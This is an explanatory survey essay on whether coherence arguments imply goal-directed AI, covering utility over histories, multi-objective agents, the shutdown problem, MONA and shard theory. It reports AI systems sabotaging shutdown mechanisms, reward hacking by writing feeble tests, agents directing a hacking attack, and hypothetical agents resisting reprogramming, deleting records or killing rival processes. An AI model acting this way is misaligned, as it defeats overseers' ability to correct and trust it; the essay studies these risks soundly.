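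One of Shah's critics replied that the coherence arguments were always about world states, and that the construction fails if the states keep no record of what the agent did. This is nearly right, because a world-state utility function can't favour twitching left over twitching right if both leave the world the same. The exception is an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes, which maximises a world-state utility function whatever it does. Shah answered that the theorem applies equally well to states and histories, so anyone who assumes preferences over world states must justify that assumption.

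World states also leave out things that people care about. A snapshot of a rich woman doesn't show whether she earned the money or stole it. Another participant suggested a compromise in which the agent scores the world at each moment and adds up the scores. Such an agent can care how long people are happy, but it can't earn points for twitching itself.

Defining a utility function over histories is useful for safety because the function can then include rules of conduct. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all*, a LessWrong essay by "deep" that reports no experiments, makes this case with a trading program. Suppose one version of such a program counts only profit in pounds, and another also subtracts a million for each illegal trade it makes.

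| Option | Profit | Utility, profit only | Utility with the rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sell wheat | £300 | 300 | 300 |
| Trade on stolen merger plans | £5,000 | 5,000 | −995,000 |
| Do nothing | £0 | 0 | 0 |

The first program uses the stolen plans and the second sells wheat. Both maximise expected utility and satisfy all the axioms, so nobody can run a money pump on either. The post's agent instead copies a pure profit-seeker whenever the profit-seeker's choice is legal, and otherwise makes no trade. On this morning it would do nothing and miss the £300.

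A rule like this is no longer absolute when the program is unsure what is legal. If the wheat sale has a probability *p* of being illegal, its expected utility is 300 − 1,000,000*p*, so the program sells as long as *p* is below 0.03%. With a smaller penalty, it would accept a higher probability of illegality.

It also matters whether the rule covers only the present trade or the program's whole future. If the program aims to make as few illegal trades as possible over its lifetime, it has a reason to stop anyone from reprogramming it, in case the new version breaks the law. A commenter raised a similar worry that a robot trying to maximise its twitching would have a reason to avoid breaking down, and might seize resources to do so. Shah agreed that such a machine could be dangerous, but his robot twitches without trying to bring about future twitches.

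Putting the rule into a utility function over world states works less well. A program whose utility depends only on its final bank balance values money from wheat and money from stolen plans equally. If its utility is also lower when the world contains records of its illegal trades, it can raise its utility by deleting the records.

### Conflict inside the agent

The first of Grace's two objections to Shah's argument is that it is about what coherence logically implies, whereas people want to know how likely different behaviours are. Coherence could make some behaviours much more probable without ruling any out.

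Her second objection is that an agent may be incoherent inside even if an observer can explain its behaviour as consistent. She describes an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It agrees to upgrade to $7 to add morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for a membership with morning classes that they can't attend. An observer could say that the program likes agreeing with salespeople. But suppose it is actually driven by preferences for better memberships and for keeping money, and weighs them differently from one decision to the next. Then it is wasting a dollar a week by its own standards, which gives it a reason to change.

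Two machines can behave the same way but have different preferences, like the couples in two parked cars. One couple are happy to sit there, while the other are stuck because one person wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. Neither car is moving, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settle their argument.

Grace guesses that agents that resolve such conflicts will mostly become more consistent versions of themselves. An agent unsure whether a red ball is worth ten blue balls or fifteen will probably settle on a fixed exchange rate of about twelve. It is much less likely to develop an unrelated desire, or to start valuing the exact sequence of choices it was going to make anyway. More consistent agents also waste less effort, whereas a company that rotates through three chief executives with different priorities spends much of its effort undoing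 its own work. Grace therefore thinks that more coherent agents will, on average, behave in ways that look more goal-directed and are somewhat more dangerous.

This answers Shah only for agents that already have something like preferences. The robot on the floor has no conflict to resolve, and neither does a creature that consistently trades fifteen blue balls for a red one on Tuesdays and ten on other days, though an owner who thinks fifteen is too many has a reason to retrain it. Grace also notes that the pressure towards coherence can't be overwhelming, since humans are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years.

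### Counting only simple utility functions

One commenter called a function like Shah's the "Texas Sharpshooter Utility Function", after the marksman who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the holes. An obvious remedy is to count only utility functions that someone could have written down before the agent acted.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, by the LessWrong user Brangus, suggests a precise criterion: a system is goal-directed if the most efficient way to predict it is to model it as a maximiser, or as something close to one. A program that predicts a robot that only twitches could print "twitch" over and over. It could also model the whole world, work out the consequences of every possible movement, and pick the one that a very peculiar utility function ranks highest, but this program would be far longer and predict no better. The best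 way to predict a chess engine, however, is to ask which move would help it win, at least for someone without the time to work through the source code by hand.

Shah objected that this proves too much. Many people without technical training get by best if they imagine that their laptop is trying to do something, yet they needn't fear that it will take over the world. One reply was that a system becomes more dangerous as the maximiser that best models it becomes more powerful, so a mouse can have goals and be harmless. Someone else doubted that the test would help with a proposed AI design. Researchers would have to work out what the design does before they could tell whether it is best modelled as a maximiser, and by then they could check directly whether it deceives people.

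In a separate discussion, one participant predicted that the behaviour of highly capable agents will tend to follow from simple utility functions and simple beliefs. This rules out behaviour that only a complicated utility function could explain. A chess engine fits the prediction because "win the game" is a much shorter description of its behaviour than a list of its moves in every position. The participant agreed, though, that the usual coherence arguments don't support the prediction. His opponent pointed out that plenty of people live by rules such as "keep your promises", which are easy to state but very complicated to express as utility functions. The participant accepted that a simple policy often describes realistic agents better than a simple goal does. Ruling out complicated utility functions could therefore exclude a law-abiding trader as well as a twitching robot.

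Bales lists simplicity among the restrictions on utility functions that might make the model informative, since simple functions take less computation and successful agents may be biased towards them. He also suggests looking for clues in how current AI systems turn out, assuming that later ones will descend from them. The probabilities need restricting too, because a man who opens his umbrella in the kitchen may be maximising his chance of staying dry if he believes, for no good reason, that water is about to pour through the ceiling.

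We could judge the danger from an AI better if we knew the scope of its utility function. Bales gives the example of a utility function that awards one point for each game of chess won, with no limit on where, when or how many. Such an agent has a reason to survive and acquire resources for as long as there are games to play. But once we know this much about an AI's goals, we may learn little more from knowing that it maximises expected utility. Bales thinks that, at least sometimes, an AI's likely goals matter more than the formal model of how it decides.

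### Why an AI would care about outcomes

A reviewer of Shah's essay thought Shah had refuted a claim that Yudkowsky never made. The reviewer read Yudkowsky as claiming only that if an agent is goal-directed, then expected utility is the right mathematics for describing it. Shah accepts this conditional claim, and notes that Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* starts by defining AI as a system that has goals. But he thinks readers of Yudkowsky come away believing the theorems show that AI will have goals. The reviewer agreed that we learn little about behaviour from the conditional claim alone.

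Yudkowsky later called Shah's argument a failure. He wrote that in almost any reinforcement-learning environment that scores later outcomes, training will penalise strategies that run in circles. An AI could in theory have an overwhelming preference for histories in which it trades fruit in a circle, but training would eliminate that preference long before anyone encountered it. Evolution did much the same to animals, which is why they mostly behave as if they ranked their desires.

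The best reply to Yudkowsky, from a commenter, divides the argument into two parts. The first has to show that an AI will care about outcomes, and the second shows that a highly competent agent that cares about outcomes will seek power and resources. Shah's point is that the second part doesn't establish the first. Yudkowsky's remark about training helps support the first part, because developers already reward language models for final answers and code that pass an automatic check. The commenter expects powerful AI to care almost exclusively about outcomes, but still thinks the first part should be argued openly because safety researchers might find a way to make it false.

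He also imagined a classroom stock market run with play money, where the teenagers don't care how much they finish with and only want the prices to show funny numbers. The market would be full of easy profits that nobody bothers to take. Someone replied that these teenagers would soon run out of money, leaving the trading to whoever behaved consistently. That is true if running out of money removes a player and at least one player is trying to make money. Whether AI systems will face similar pressure depends on how developers choose and train them.

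Training on outcomes doesn't settle what the trained system will value, either. Levine's survey *Math for AI Safety* (2026), which invites other mathematicians into the field, warns that an agent trained to maximise a reward often does not adopt that reward as its utility function. The difference is most likely to show in conditions unlike those of its training. Yudkowsky's argument therefore gives good reason to expect systems that steer effectively towards outcomes, but weaker reason to expect that they will care about nothing else.

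### Will developers build world-state maximisers?

In the post, deep grants that Yudkowsky's real worry is practical: agents that care only about the state of the world might be easier to train and might outcompete other agents.

Agents that ignore rules are probably somewhat easier to train than agents that follow them. A trading firm sees its profit every day, but a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal. The post suggests that training a rule-following trader would cost at most roughly twice as much, because a developer could train a ruthless trader first, then train a second system to imitate it except where it breaks the rules. This assumes that the ruthless trader is safe to have around while the second system learns from it, which the post says would not hold for a superintelligence. Some rules are also hard to grade. If the rule is "don't deceive us", a system that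 lies skilfully enough will be graded as following it.

On competitiveness, the post cites chess engines, which play far better than any human and consider only legal moves. They don't hack the opponent's computer, but a commenter on Shah's essay described how an engine that learns from its own games might come close. Searching many positions uses up memory, and when a computer runs out, the operating system may shut down other programs to free some. The engine can then search more positions and win more often, so training would reinforce whatever style of search used up the memory. The engine would have learned to kill its rivals' processes without representing them at all. This is a thought experiment, but every step is ordinary computing, and it shows that restricting an agent's moves doesn't restrict their side effects.

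On deployment, deep expects the leading AI companies to prefer constrained agents as long as they want to sell useful products and stay on good terms with society. A company that believes it is in a race to superintelligence may decide otherwise. If unconstrained agents get out, their success will depend on how far they outclass everyone else and how well people oversee them. These are reasonable guesses about incentives, but a company's systems can behave differently from what it wanted to deploy. Levine recounts that in the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, hundreds of AI agents were given the goal of hacking the site by another AI agent, not by a human. Yudkowsky cites the attack as an example of what outcome-based training produces. It is good evidence that such agents can pursue a goal no human assigned, but it can't show that they cared only about outcomes.

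The post's most concrete example of an alternative is a training method called MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action according to all the reward that follows it, including reward many steps later. An AI can therefore learn to set up a trick early and collect on it afterwards, which researchers call multi-step reward hacking. With the method in *MONA* (2025), training considers only the current step, and scores it as

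score = immediate reward + overseer's approval.

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much better the rest of the task will go because of the action. The AI can still learn to take steps whose benefits come later, but only if the overseer can see that they are worth taking.

Suppose a coding AI writes tests for a program, then writes the program, and earns reward only at the end, for passing its own tests.

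| First step | Reward at the end | Overseer's approval of the first step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thorough tests | 6 | 5 |
| Tests that almost anything passes | 10 | 1 |

Ordinary training favours the feeble tests because they earn a reward of 10, against 6 for the thorough ones. MONA gives the first step no credit for the later reward, so it favours the thorough tests, which earn 5 against 1. The AI gains nothing by pursuing a plan that the overseer can't follow, and the plan probably has drawbacks of its own.

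The AI can still cheat within a single step, for instance by writing tests that only look thorough. *MONA* presents this as a worthwhile trade-off because single-step cheating is easier to deal with. But an overseer won't approve a brilliant first move they don't understand, so the AI may never learn to make it. The post takes MONA as a sign that simple versions of the idea more or less work. It expresses less certainty about how anyone would confirm that an AI had come to care about its rules in a way that would last as it became more capable.

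### Goals as predictions

Bales would like researchers to keep using expected utility, but alongside other models. One he suggests is predictive processing, a theory from cognitive science that treats the mind as a system that predicts its own sensations. Levine's survey presents a model of this kind alongside the utility maximiser.

Both of Levine's agents have a world-model, which covers how the hidden state of the world produces observations and how actions change that state. The utility maximiser also has a utility for every complete history. It updates its beliefs exactly by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, and chooses the policy with the highest expected utility. Levine calls the other agent an active predictor. It makes do with approximate beliefs, since exact updating takes too much computation in a large world. Instead of a utility function it has a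 goal distribution *g*, which gives a high probability to the observations it would like to receive. Its surprise at an observation *x* is −log g(x), and it looks for a policy with a low value of

expected total surprise − information it expects to gain.

Suppose a creature's goal distribution assigns a probability of 0.98 to feeling warm and 0.02 to feeling cold. With natural logarithms, warmth has a surprise of about 0.02 and cold about 3.91. If the creature does nothing, it has a 20% chance of feeling warm, so its expected surprise is about 3.13. Putting on a coat raises that chance to 90% and lowers the expected surprise to about 0.41. The creature therefore puts on the coat, which makes its prediction of warmth more likely to come true.

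Minimising the expected surprise term is equivalent to maximising expected utility if the utility of an observation x is log g(x), added up over time. The difference is in the second term, which rewards information. A utility maximiser looks at a thermometer only if the reading might improve a later decision. An active predictor's objective rewards the information immediately, as a substitute for planning ahead that takes less computation.

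The creature's goals concern what it observes, not what it does, so a twitch can't help satisfy them unless the creature can feel itself twitching. This makes the model less permissive than Shah's construction. But to predict the creature's behaviour, an observer still has to know what is in *g*, just as with a utility function.

An observer can't work out an agent's utility function from its behaviour alone, because the same actions fit many combinations of goals and beliefs. An observer who already knows the goal can infer more about the beliefs. Levine reports a theorem by Richens and Everitt showing that, under certain conditions, the choices of a sufficiently competent agent reveal its causal model of the parts of the world that affect its utility. Suppose an AI is trying to cure patients of two types. Drug B cures 30% of either type, and drug A works only on the first. Experimenters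 tell the AI what share of patients are of the first type and gradually raise that share, and the AI switches from B to A when it reaches 50%. The AI is therefore acting as if A cures 60% of first-type patients, since half of 60% is 30%. But if the observer didn't know that the AI was trying to cure people, the switch at 50% could equally reflect a different estimate of A's cure rate and some concern about its price.

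## How one agent can combine several objectives

Whether an AI with many objectives would be safer than an AI with only one depends partly on how it combines them. Some methods produce an ordinary expected-utility maximiser whose utility function has more terms, while others produce an agent that no utility function can describe.

The simplest method is *scalarisation*, which turns several scores into one number, usually by multiplying each score by a weight and adding up the results. Developers do this routinely. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), for example, trains AI agents to search for information and answer questions. Each attempt gets one score for the accuracy of its answer and another for its progress in retrieving information, both between 0 and 1, and its reward is

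answer score + 0.25 × retrieval score.

An attempt that scores 0.6 for its answer and 0.2 for retrieval earns 0.65, while one that scores 0.5 and 0.8 earns 0.70. Good retrieval can therefore make up for a slightly worse answer, but not for a worthless one, which earns at most 0.25, compared with at least 1 for a perfect answer. An agent that maximised the expected value of this reward would pursue both objectives through a single utility function.

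### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that gives coherent agents a reason to use weighted sums. He was writing about a society and its members, but the mathematics also applies to an agent and its parts. Suppose that each part maximises the expected value of its own utility function, that the whole agent also satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and that they all use the same probabilities. Suppose also that the whole respects unanimity, meaning that it is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its parts are, and prefers one whenever all its parts do. Then the whole maximises a weighted sum of its parts' utilities, with no negative weights.

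To see why, take an agent with one part that wants granite spheres and another that wants copper cubes. Each part's utility is the number of objects it gets. A fair coin toss between ten spheres and ten cubes gives each part an expected utility of 5, and so does a guarantee of five spheres and five cubes. Both parts are indifferent between the two, so the whole agent must be too. Because the whole agent maximises expected utility, it values the toss at the average of its values for ten spheres and ten cubes. It must therefore value five of each at that same average, with no bonus for balance. The same reasoning applies to every other mixture, so the agent's utility must be a weighted sum of its parts' utilities, plus a constant that doesn't affect its choices.

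The theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be. An agent could give spheres a weight of 0.99 and cubes 0.01 and still respect unanimity, because between two options that were equally good for spheres, it would prefer the one that was better for cubes.

### Ten spheres, ten cubes or four of each

Suppose this agent must choose between ten spheres, ten cubes, and four of each. The options' scores for spheres and cubes are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). If spheres have weight *w* and cubes have weight 1 − *w*, the weighted sums are 10*w*, 10(1 − *w*) and 4. Either *w* or 1 − *w* is at least a half, so either ten spheres or ten cubes always scores at least 5. No choice of weights makes the agent pick four of each, even though neither of the other options is better for both parts.

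An agent that doesn't want to neglect either part could instead maximise the lower of the two scores. It would then pick four of each, because every other option scores 0 for one part. But if the agent can also toss a fair coin to choose between ten spheres and ten cubes, its decision depends on whether it takes the minimum before or after the toss.

| Option | Weighted sum, equal weights | Expected value of the lower score | Lower of the two expected scores |
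| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten spheres | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Ten cubes | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Four of each | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Coin toss | 5 | 0 | 5 |

An agent that takes the lower score in each outcome, and then averages over outcomes, still picks four of each. It is an expected-utility maximiser whose utility is the number of spheres or the number of cubes, whichever is smaller. But it doesn't respect unanimity, because both parts prefer the coin toss, which gives each an expected score of 5 instead of the guaranteed 4.

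An agent that maximises the lower of its two parts' expected scores picks the coin toss. It respects unanimity, but like the parent with one sweet and two children, it strictly prefers the toss to either possible result, so it can't be an expected-utility maximiser.

This agent could also lose money. If the coin gives it ten spheres, its lower score is 0. Another toss would raise the lower expected score to 5, so the agent would pay a penny to toss again. It would then pay for yet another toss, whichever way the coin landed. It can avoid this by judging its whole plan from before the first toss, when both parts had an equal chance. Thornley's agents with preferential gaps protect themselves in a similar way, by remembering what they have turned down.

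Much of the conflict comes from assuming that each part's utility rises in proportion to the number of objects. If utility is instead the square root of that number, four of each gives each part a utility of 2, whereas ten spheres gives one part about 3.2 and the other nothing. With equal weights, the weighted sum is now higher for four of each (4 against 3.2). Both parts also prefer four of each to the toss, which gives each an expected utility of about 1.6. So an expected-utility maximiser can care about balance, and choosing a compromise doesn't show that an agent isn't one.

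### Limits and strict priorities

When objectives are weighted, a large enough gain in one can make up for a loss in any other. People often want something stricter, such as a limit that the agent must respect however much it could gain elsewhere. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, consider a self-driving taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. They show that if an agent maximises one expected score subject to limits on others, its preferences can violate both the independence and continuity axioms.

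Suppose the taxi maximises its expected fares as long as its expected energy use is no more than 10 units.

| Plan | Fares | Energy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| City route | £50 | 10 |
| Short route | £40 | 10 |
| Airport route | £80 | 14 |
| Stay parked | £0 | 0 |

The taxi prefers the city route to the airport route because the airport route exceeds its energy limit. Now suppose the taxi works only if a coin lands heads and otherwise stays parked. Its expected energy use is 5 with the city route and 7 with the airport route. Both plans are now within the limit, so it chooses the airport route for the higher fares. This reversal violates independence, because the chance of staying parked is the same in both plans.

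The taxi's preferences also violate continuity. It prefers the city route to the short route, and the short route to the airport. But if the city route has even a one-in-a-million chance of a diversion to the airport, its expected energy use is slightly above 10, and the taxi takes the short route.

An agent with *lexicographic* preferences compares options on its most important objective and uses the next objective only to break ties, as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only if they share the first. Its preferences can satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence, but they violate continuity. No single real-valued utility function can represent such preferences in general.

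In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue that safe AI needs strict priorities of this sort. "Non-Archimedean" means that some differences in utility are infinitely larger than others. They are trying to solve the shutdown problem, which is to design an AI that shuts down when someone presses a button, neither prevents nor causes the button press, and otherwise does its job well. Thornley had proved that an AI with a preference about whether the button is pressed will try to get the outcome it prefers, and that an AI discriminating enough to be useful will often have such a preference.

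Benavoli and colleagues reach the same impasse when the AI adds the value of its task to a fixed value for being on or off. They propose making the AI's preference about shutdown depend on the instruction, so that shutting down is better if the human says to shut down, and staying on is better if the human says to stay on. They also propose giving this preference lexical priority over the task, so that no gain from the task can outweigh it. By contrast, a penalty of 1,000 for evading shutdown would deter an AI that could gain 100 by carrying on, but not one that could gain 2,000.

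Benavoli and colleagues want incomplete preferences for a different reason. Developers often train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers, and people have to pick one. Someone who finds two answers incomparable may pick one today and the other tomorrow, which will look irrational to the AI. In Benavoli and colleagues' model, an AI always stays under the supervision of a fully rational human. If the human's rationality is limited, the AI stays under supervision only if it keeps track of its uncertainty about what the human wants. Letting people say that two answers are incomparable would stop the AI from mistaking incomparability for error.

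Strict priorities can keep an AI from doing its task when outcomes are uncertain, because two real courses of action almost never give exactly the same probability that it will shut down when told to. If the AI compares those probabilities first, it may spend all its effort raising the figure from 99.999% to 99.9999%. A priority that only forbids certain acts, such as disabling the switch, would avoid this, but somebody would have to specify which acts it forbids. The proofs also show only what is necessary in a particular model of humans and AI, which is a weaker claim than the "requires" in the title.

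There is some evidence that language models lack the priority that Benavoli and colleagues want. Their paper cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all released in 2025, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most of the models Schlatter's team tested resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, the part of the input that developers intend to take precedence over the user's requests.

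### A committee that must agree

An agent can also combine its objectives without a formula for comparing them. In *Why Subagents?*, John Wentworth models such an agent as a committee of *subagents*, each with its own preferences. The committee makes a trade only if no member objects.

His example is a committee that orders pizza. One member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and neither cares whether the pizza also has the other's topping. Both will swap a plain pizza for one with either topping, or a pizza with one topping for a pizza with both. But the pepperoni lover vetoes swapping a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, and the mushroom lover vetoes the reverse. The committee has a preferential gap between the two and keeps whichever it already has.

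No trader can run a money pump on this committee. A money pump would return the members to the same pizza with less money, which would leave both worse off if they both value money. But neither member accepts a trade that makes them worse off, so no series of accepted trades can have that result.

Wentworth shows that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences without cycles, given a finite number of options. Each member ranks the options on their own scale, and the committee prefers one option to another if the first is at least as high on every scale and higher on at least one. The pizza example needs two members, but more complicated preferences may need many more. If there are infinitely many options, the committee may need infinitely many members.

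A committee can also have a *hidden state*, something inside it that affects its choices but that outsiders can't see. Suppose Ana and Ben each own an identical gold coin. Ana likes apples, Ben likes pears, and each cares only about their own property. A dealer buys one coin for £10 from whichever of them answers the door. Either way, an outsider sees that the pair now own one coin and £10. A grocer then offers them a £10 crate of apples or a £10 crate of pears. The pair buy apples if Ana sold her coin and pears if Ben sold his.

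To the outsider, the pair's preferences depend on their history, because they buy different things with the same visible holdings. The hidden state is who has the cash. The grocer can't exploit the difference by offering to swap the apples for pears at a small fee, since the apples belong to Ana and she has no use for pears. The pair will also never move from "Ana has the £10" to "Ben has the £10", because Ana would veto it. Wentworth says that financial markets work like this on a larger scale. They are the standard example of a system that is hard to exploit, but a market as a whole generally has no utility function, because its behaviour depends on how wealth is distributed among its traders.

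This is a counterexample to the claim that an agent must have a single utility function to avoid exploitation. However, the pizza committee's preferences don't determine whether it takes pepperoni or mushroom when it has no pizza and must choose one, so an observer would also need to know how it breaks a deadlock. Wentworth leaves out uncertainty and calls it a wide-open problem. Unanimous consent can also be wasteful. If one member wants spheres, the other wants cubes, and the committee holds four of each, one of them will veto any trade of all eight for ten of one kind. If the offer came every day, alternating between spheres and cubes would give them an average of five of each per day instead of four, but they would need a way to hold each other to the deal. Wentworth considers this possibility in *Why Not Subagents?*.

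A veto would protect people only if some part of the agent cared about them. A part that blocked any plan to disable the off switch would be very useful, but designers would have to make it care about the off switch in the right way, which is much the same problem as making a whole agent do so.

### Is one reward enough?

Reinforcement learning researchers have had a similar argument about rewards. In 2021, *Reward is enough*, by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, proposed that maximising a single reward in a rich environment could produce all the abilities we associate with intelligence. In the paper's example, which resembles those used in warnings about AI, an agent that earns one point for each round pebble it collects might have to learn about tides, persuade people to help, quarry and shape new pebbles, and found a pebble-collecting corporation.

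Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, were struck by how closely the pebble collector, which Silver and his colleagues had presented as good news, resembles the paperclip maximiser. They would give an agent a separate reward for each objective. Silver's group had said that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, but Vamplew and colleagues answer that weighted sums can miss some of the best compromises, as they do with four spheres and four cubes, and that a single number can't represent lexicographic priorities.

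They also appeal to biology. Evolution selects for reproduction, but it has produced animals with separate drives for food, water, company and avoiding pain. Some brain regions may value these on something like a common scale, but their relative values change with context, so food is worth more to a hungry animal. This is good evidence that animals don't give each drive a fixed weight, but weaker evidence against a single utility function, because such a function can count hunger as part of the outcome.

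Their practical arguments are stronger. An agent that keeps a separate score for each objective can learn about all of them at once and adjust quickly when people change their priorities. It can also explain which objectives it sacrificed for others. If a parrot gets loose in an automated factory, an AI that has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production can recognise that it doesn't know the right trade-off, and ask someone or shut down safely. Vamplew and colleagues admit that a superintelligent agent might still deceive its overseers.

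Sutton's *reward hypothesis* holds that any goal can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single reward. Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly when this is true. They represent a goal as a preference ordering over lotteries whose outcomes are finite histories of observations and actions. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some point in time onwards, the lottery over histories it produces is always at least as good. On these definitions, a reward that depends only on the agent's latest step can capture the goal if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms, four of which are von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

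The fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*, concerns how a step affects the importance of what follows it. If the axioms hold, the utility of taking step *t* and then experiencing history *h* is

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h)

where r(t) is the reward for the step and γ(t), a discount factor, is between 0 and 1. Suppose that one future is worth 10 more than another and that γ(t) is 0.9. After step *t*, the better future is worth 9 more. A step may shrink the difference between two futures, or remove it entirely, but it can't reverse which of them is better.

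Many sensible goals break this axiom. Suppose a robot has to clean the kitchen once and the hall once, in either order. If cleaning the kitchen first is at least as good as cleaning the hall first, the axiom implies that cleaning the kitchen is still at least as good after the robot has just cleaned it. Cleaning the kitchen twice is then no worse than cleaning both rooms. If cleaning the hall first is better, the same argument applies to the hall. Letting the reward depend on a record of which rooms are already clean fixes the problem.

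If preferences satisfy only the first four axioms, a single reward number per step is still enough, provided that it can depend on the whole history so far. The reward for each step is then the amount by which that step raises the utility of the history. Calculating this reward may take more memory than any real agent or trainer has.

Having several objectives doesn't by itself rule out a single reward. Vamplew and colleagues are right that an agent maximising a weighted sum of spheres and cubes never picks four of each, but an agent maximising the smaller of the two counts does, and that count is also a single number. A single reward can't express lexicographic priorities, limits on expected energy use, or a preference for a coin toss over either of its results. According to Bowling and colleagues, separate rewards can express more goals than one reward can, but the extra goals violate at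 least one axiom. The dispute is about whether those goals are mistakes.

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) think that a designer's goals need not satisfy the axioms that would let a reward function express them. The completeness axiom, for example, excludes the goals of a designer who finds happiness and justice incomparable. Abel, who also worked on *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, doesn't want to abandon rewards. The three authors ask designers to know what they give up when they write a goal as a reward function.

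### Agents with targets

Living things keep their temperature, water and salt near target levels, which biologists call *homeostasis*. Too much and too little are both harmful, so they rarely want as much as possible of anything. A designer could give an AI similar goals by penalising the square of each variable's distance from its target and adding up the penalties. Being 2 units off on one variable then gives a penalty of 4, while being 1 unit off on each of two variables gives a total penalty of 2, so the agent tends to reduce its largest deviation first. It would still be an expected-utility maximiser with one utility function, but it would have no use for an endless supply of anything it had a target for.

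Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested whether language models can balance several such objectives. They ran two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on four simple tasks, with ten episodes of 100 steps per model on each task. In one task the model manages two independent variables, each with its own target. At every step each variable changes by a random amount between −5 and +3, and the model decides how much to add to each. It earns a point for every unit it adds, but if a variable is more than 10 units from its target, it loses 10 points per unit of distance. It therefore loses 200 points a step when a variable is 20 units too high. The model can't remove anything, so it has to wait for the random changes, which average −1, to bring the level down.

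Another task rewards keeping two totals balanced and sets no upper target for either. The model has totals of 110 and 120 and can add up to ten units per step, with diminishing returns and a penalty for letting the totals drift apart. Adding all ten units to the smaller total makes the two equal and earns about 8.7 points with no penalty. Adding them to the larger total earns about 8.0 points but incurs a penalty of 9.

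The models received a separate score for each objective and the full history of the episode at every step. In some episodes they did well throughout. In many others they behaved sensibly for tens of steps before failing by pushing one variable far past its target, persistently neglecting one objective, or repeating a pattern of actions that the task didn't call for. They could wait for a single variable to come down, but not when they had two to manage, even though the two didn't affect each other.

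Pihlakas and Kuriakose say these failures resemble the behaviour of runaway optimisers. But the behaviour lost points, so the models were not maximising their scores at the expense of what the designers wanted. They acknowledge that the escalation might be a form of self-imitation, in which a model copies its own recent actions regardless of the results. A model that added 5, 6 and 7 units in its last three steps may add 8 because 8 continues the series. Such a model would manage several objectives poorly, but it would not have one overriding goal.

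The results are evidence against the assumption that giving an AI several objectives is enough to make it balance them. They give little indication of how often newer or larger models would fail in this way. Pihlakas and Kuriakose identified the patterns by reading logs, not with an automatic test, and Pihlakas has cautioned that the plots for the homeostasis tasks don't separate the models' errors from the deviations the simulation imposed.

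## How training could produce many context-dependent values

Shard theory is an attempt to predict what a trained system will pursue, given that, as Levine warned, it often does not adopt its reward as its utility function. In *Shard Theory*, a series of essays on LessWrong, Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022) argue that reinforcement learning produces a collection of *shards*, which are learned influences on decisions that are active only in some contexts. An example is the pull towards juice that a child feels when juice is nearby. If they are right, training will tend to produce neither a single utility function nor a list of objectives with fixed weights.

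### The infant and the juice

The essays take human learning as their model. Quintin Pope said on the podcast AXRP (2023) that the genome gives the cortex a starting structure with little information about behaviour. The infant then learns to predict what it will sense next, while reward signals strengthen the computations that came before them. Pope compares this with the training of language models, which first learn to predict text and then get a smaller amount of reinforcement learning.

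Suppose an infant's hand closes on a juice pouch by chance and brings it to the infant's mouth. The taste of sugar sets off a reward signal, which makes the infant more likely to reach for a pouch next time. In a simple mathematical version, the infant reaches for a pouch it can see with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

where θ is a number that learning can change. Under the most basic *policy gradient* rule, a method that adjusts behaviour directly, each rewarded reach changes θ by

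step size × reward × (1 − p).

Suppose θ starts at 0, and the step size and the reward are both 1. The infant reaches half the time at first. After one sip, θ is 0.5 and the infant reaches 62% of the time, rising to 71% after two sips. The reward appears in the rule for changing θ but not in the formula for *p*, so the infant can learn to reach for juice without knowing that rewards exist. If a separate number governs what the infant does when the juice is in a closed cupboard, these two sips don't change that number. Real networks use many of the same numbers in different situations, so some learning spreads, mostly to similar situations.

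Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, described the later stages in *Shard Theory in Nine Theses* (2022). As the infant's model of the world improves, the model comes to represent juice as an object, and the infant is drawn to that object instead of to the sensation of sweetness. The infant also learns to plan. If remembering a drink of juice has often led to a plan that ended in juice, reward will have strengthened the habit of remembering it in similar situations. Shard theorists call this "bidding" for plans. The juice shard affects the planning only by changing what the planner considers, in ways that have led to juice before.

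### Why reward need not become the goal

Alex Turner applies this to AI in his essay in the series, *Reward is not the optimization target*. He calls an agent a *reward optimiser* if it would reliably choose getting the reward over doing the task when it could have only one. A person like this would rather have the brain's reward signal for pizza than the pizza. Turner denies that reinforcement learning produces such agents by default.

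In his example, a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. While the robot does this, its network is processing rubbish, bins and arm movements, so each press strengthens computations about those things. Later the robot may find out what the button does. That alone gives it no reason to press the button, because pressing it puts no rubbish in the bin. The robot may even have a reason to avoid the button, since pressing it would train the robot to press it again instead of cleaning up.

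Mathematicians have proved that some reinforcement learning algorithms eventually find the behaviour with the highest reward, but the proofs assume the agent explores thoroughly. Turner points out that a person who explored like that would have to try every drug. A participant in the discussion of LawrenceC's post imagined a bug in the computer game StarCraft that pays a million points for one exact sequence of 300 actions. Even with only two possible actions at each step, random play would find the sequence less than once in 10⁹⁰ attempts, and training can't strengthen behaviour that never occurs.

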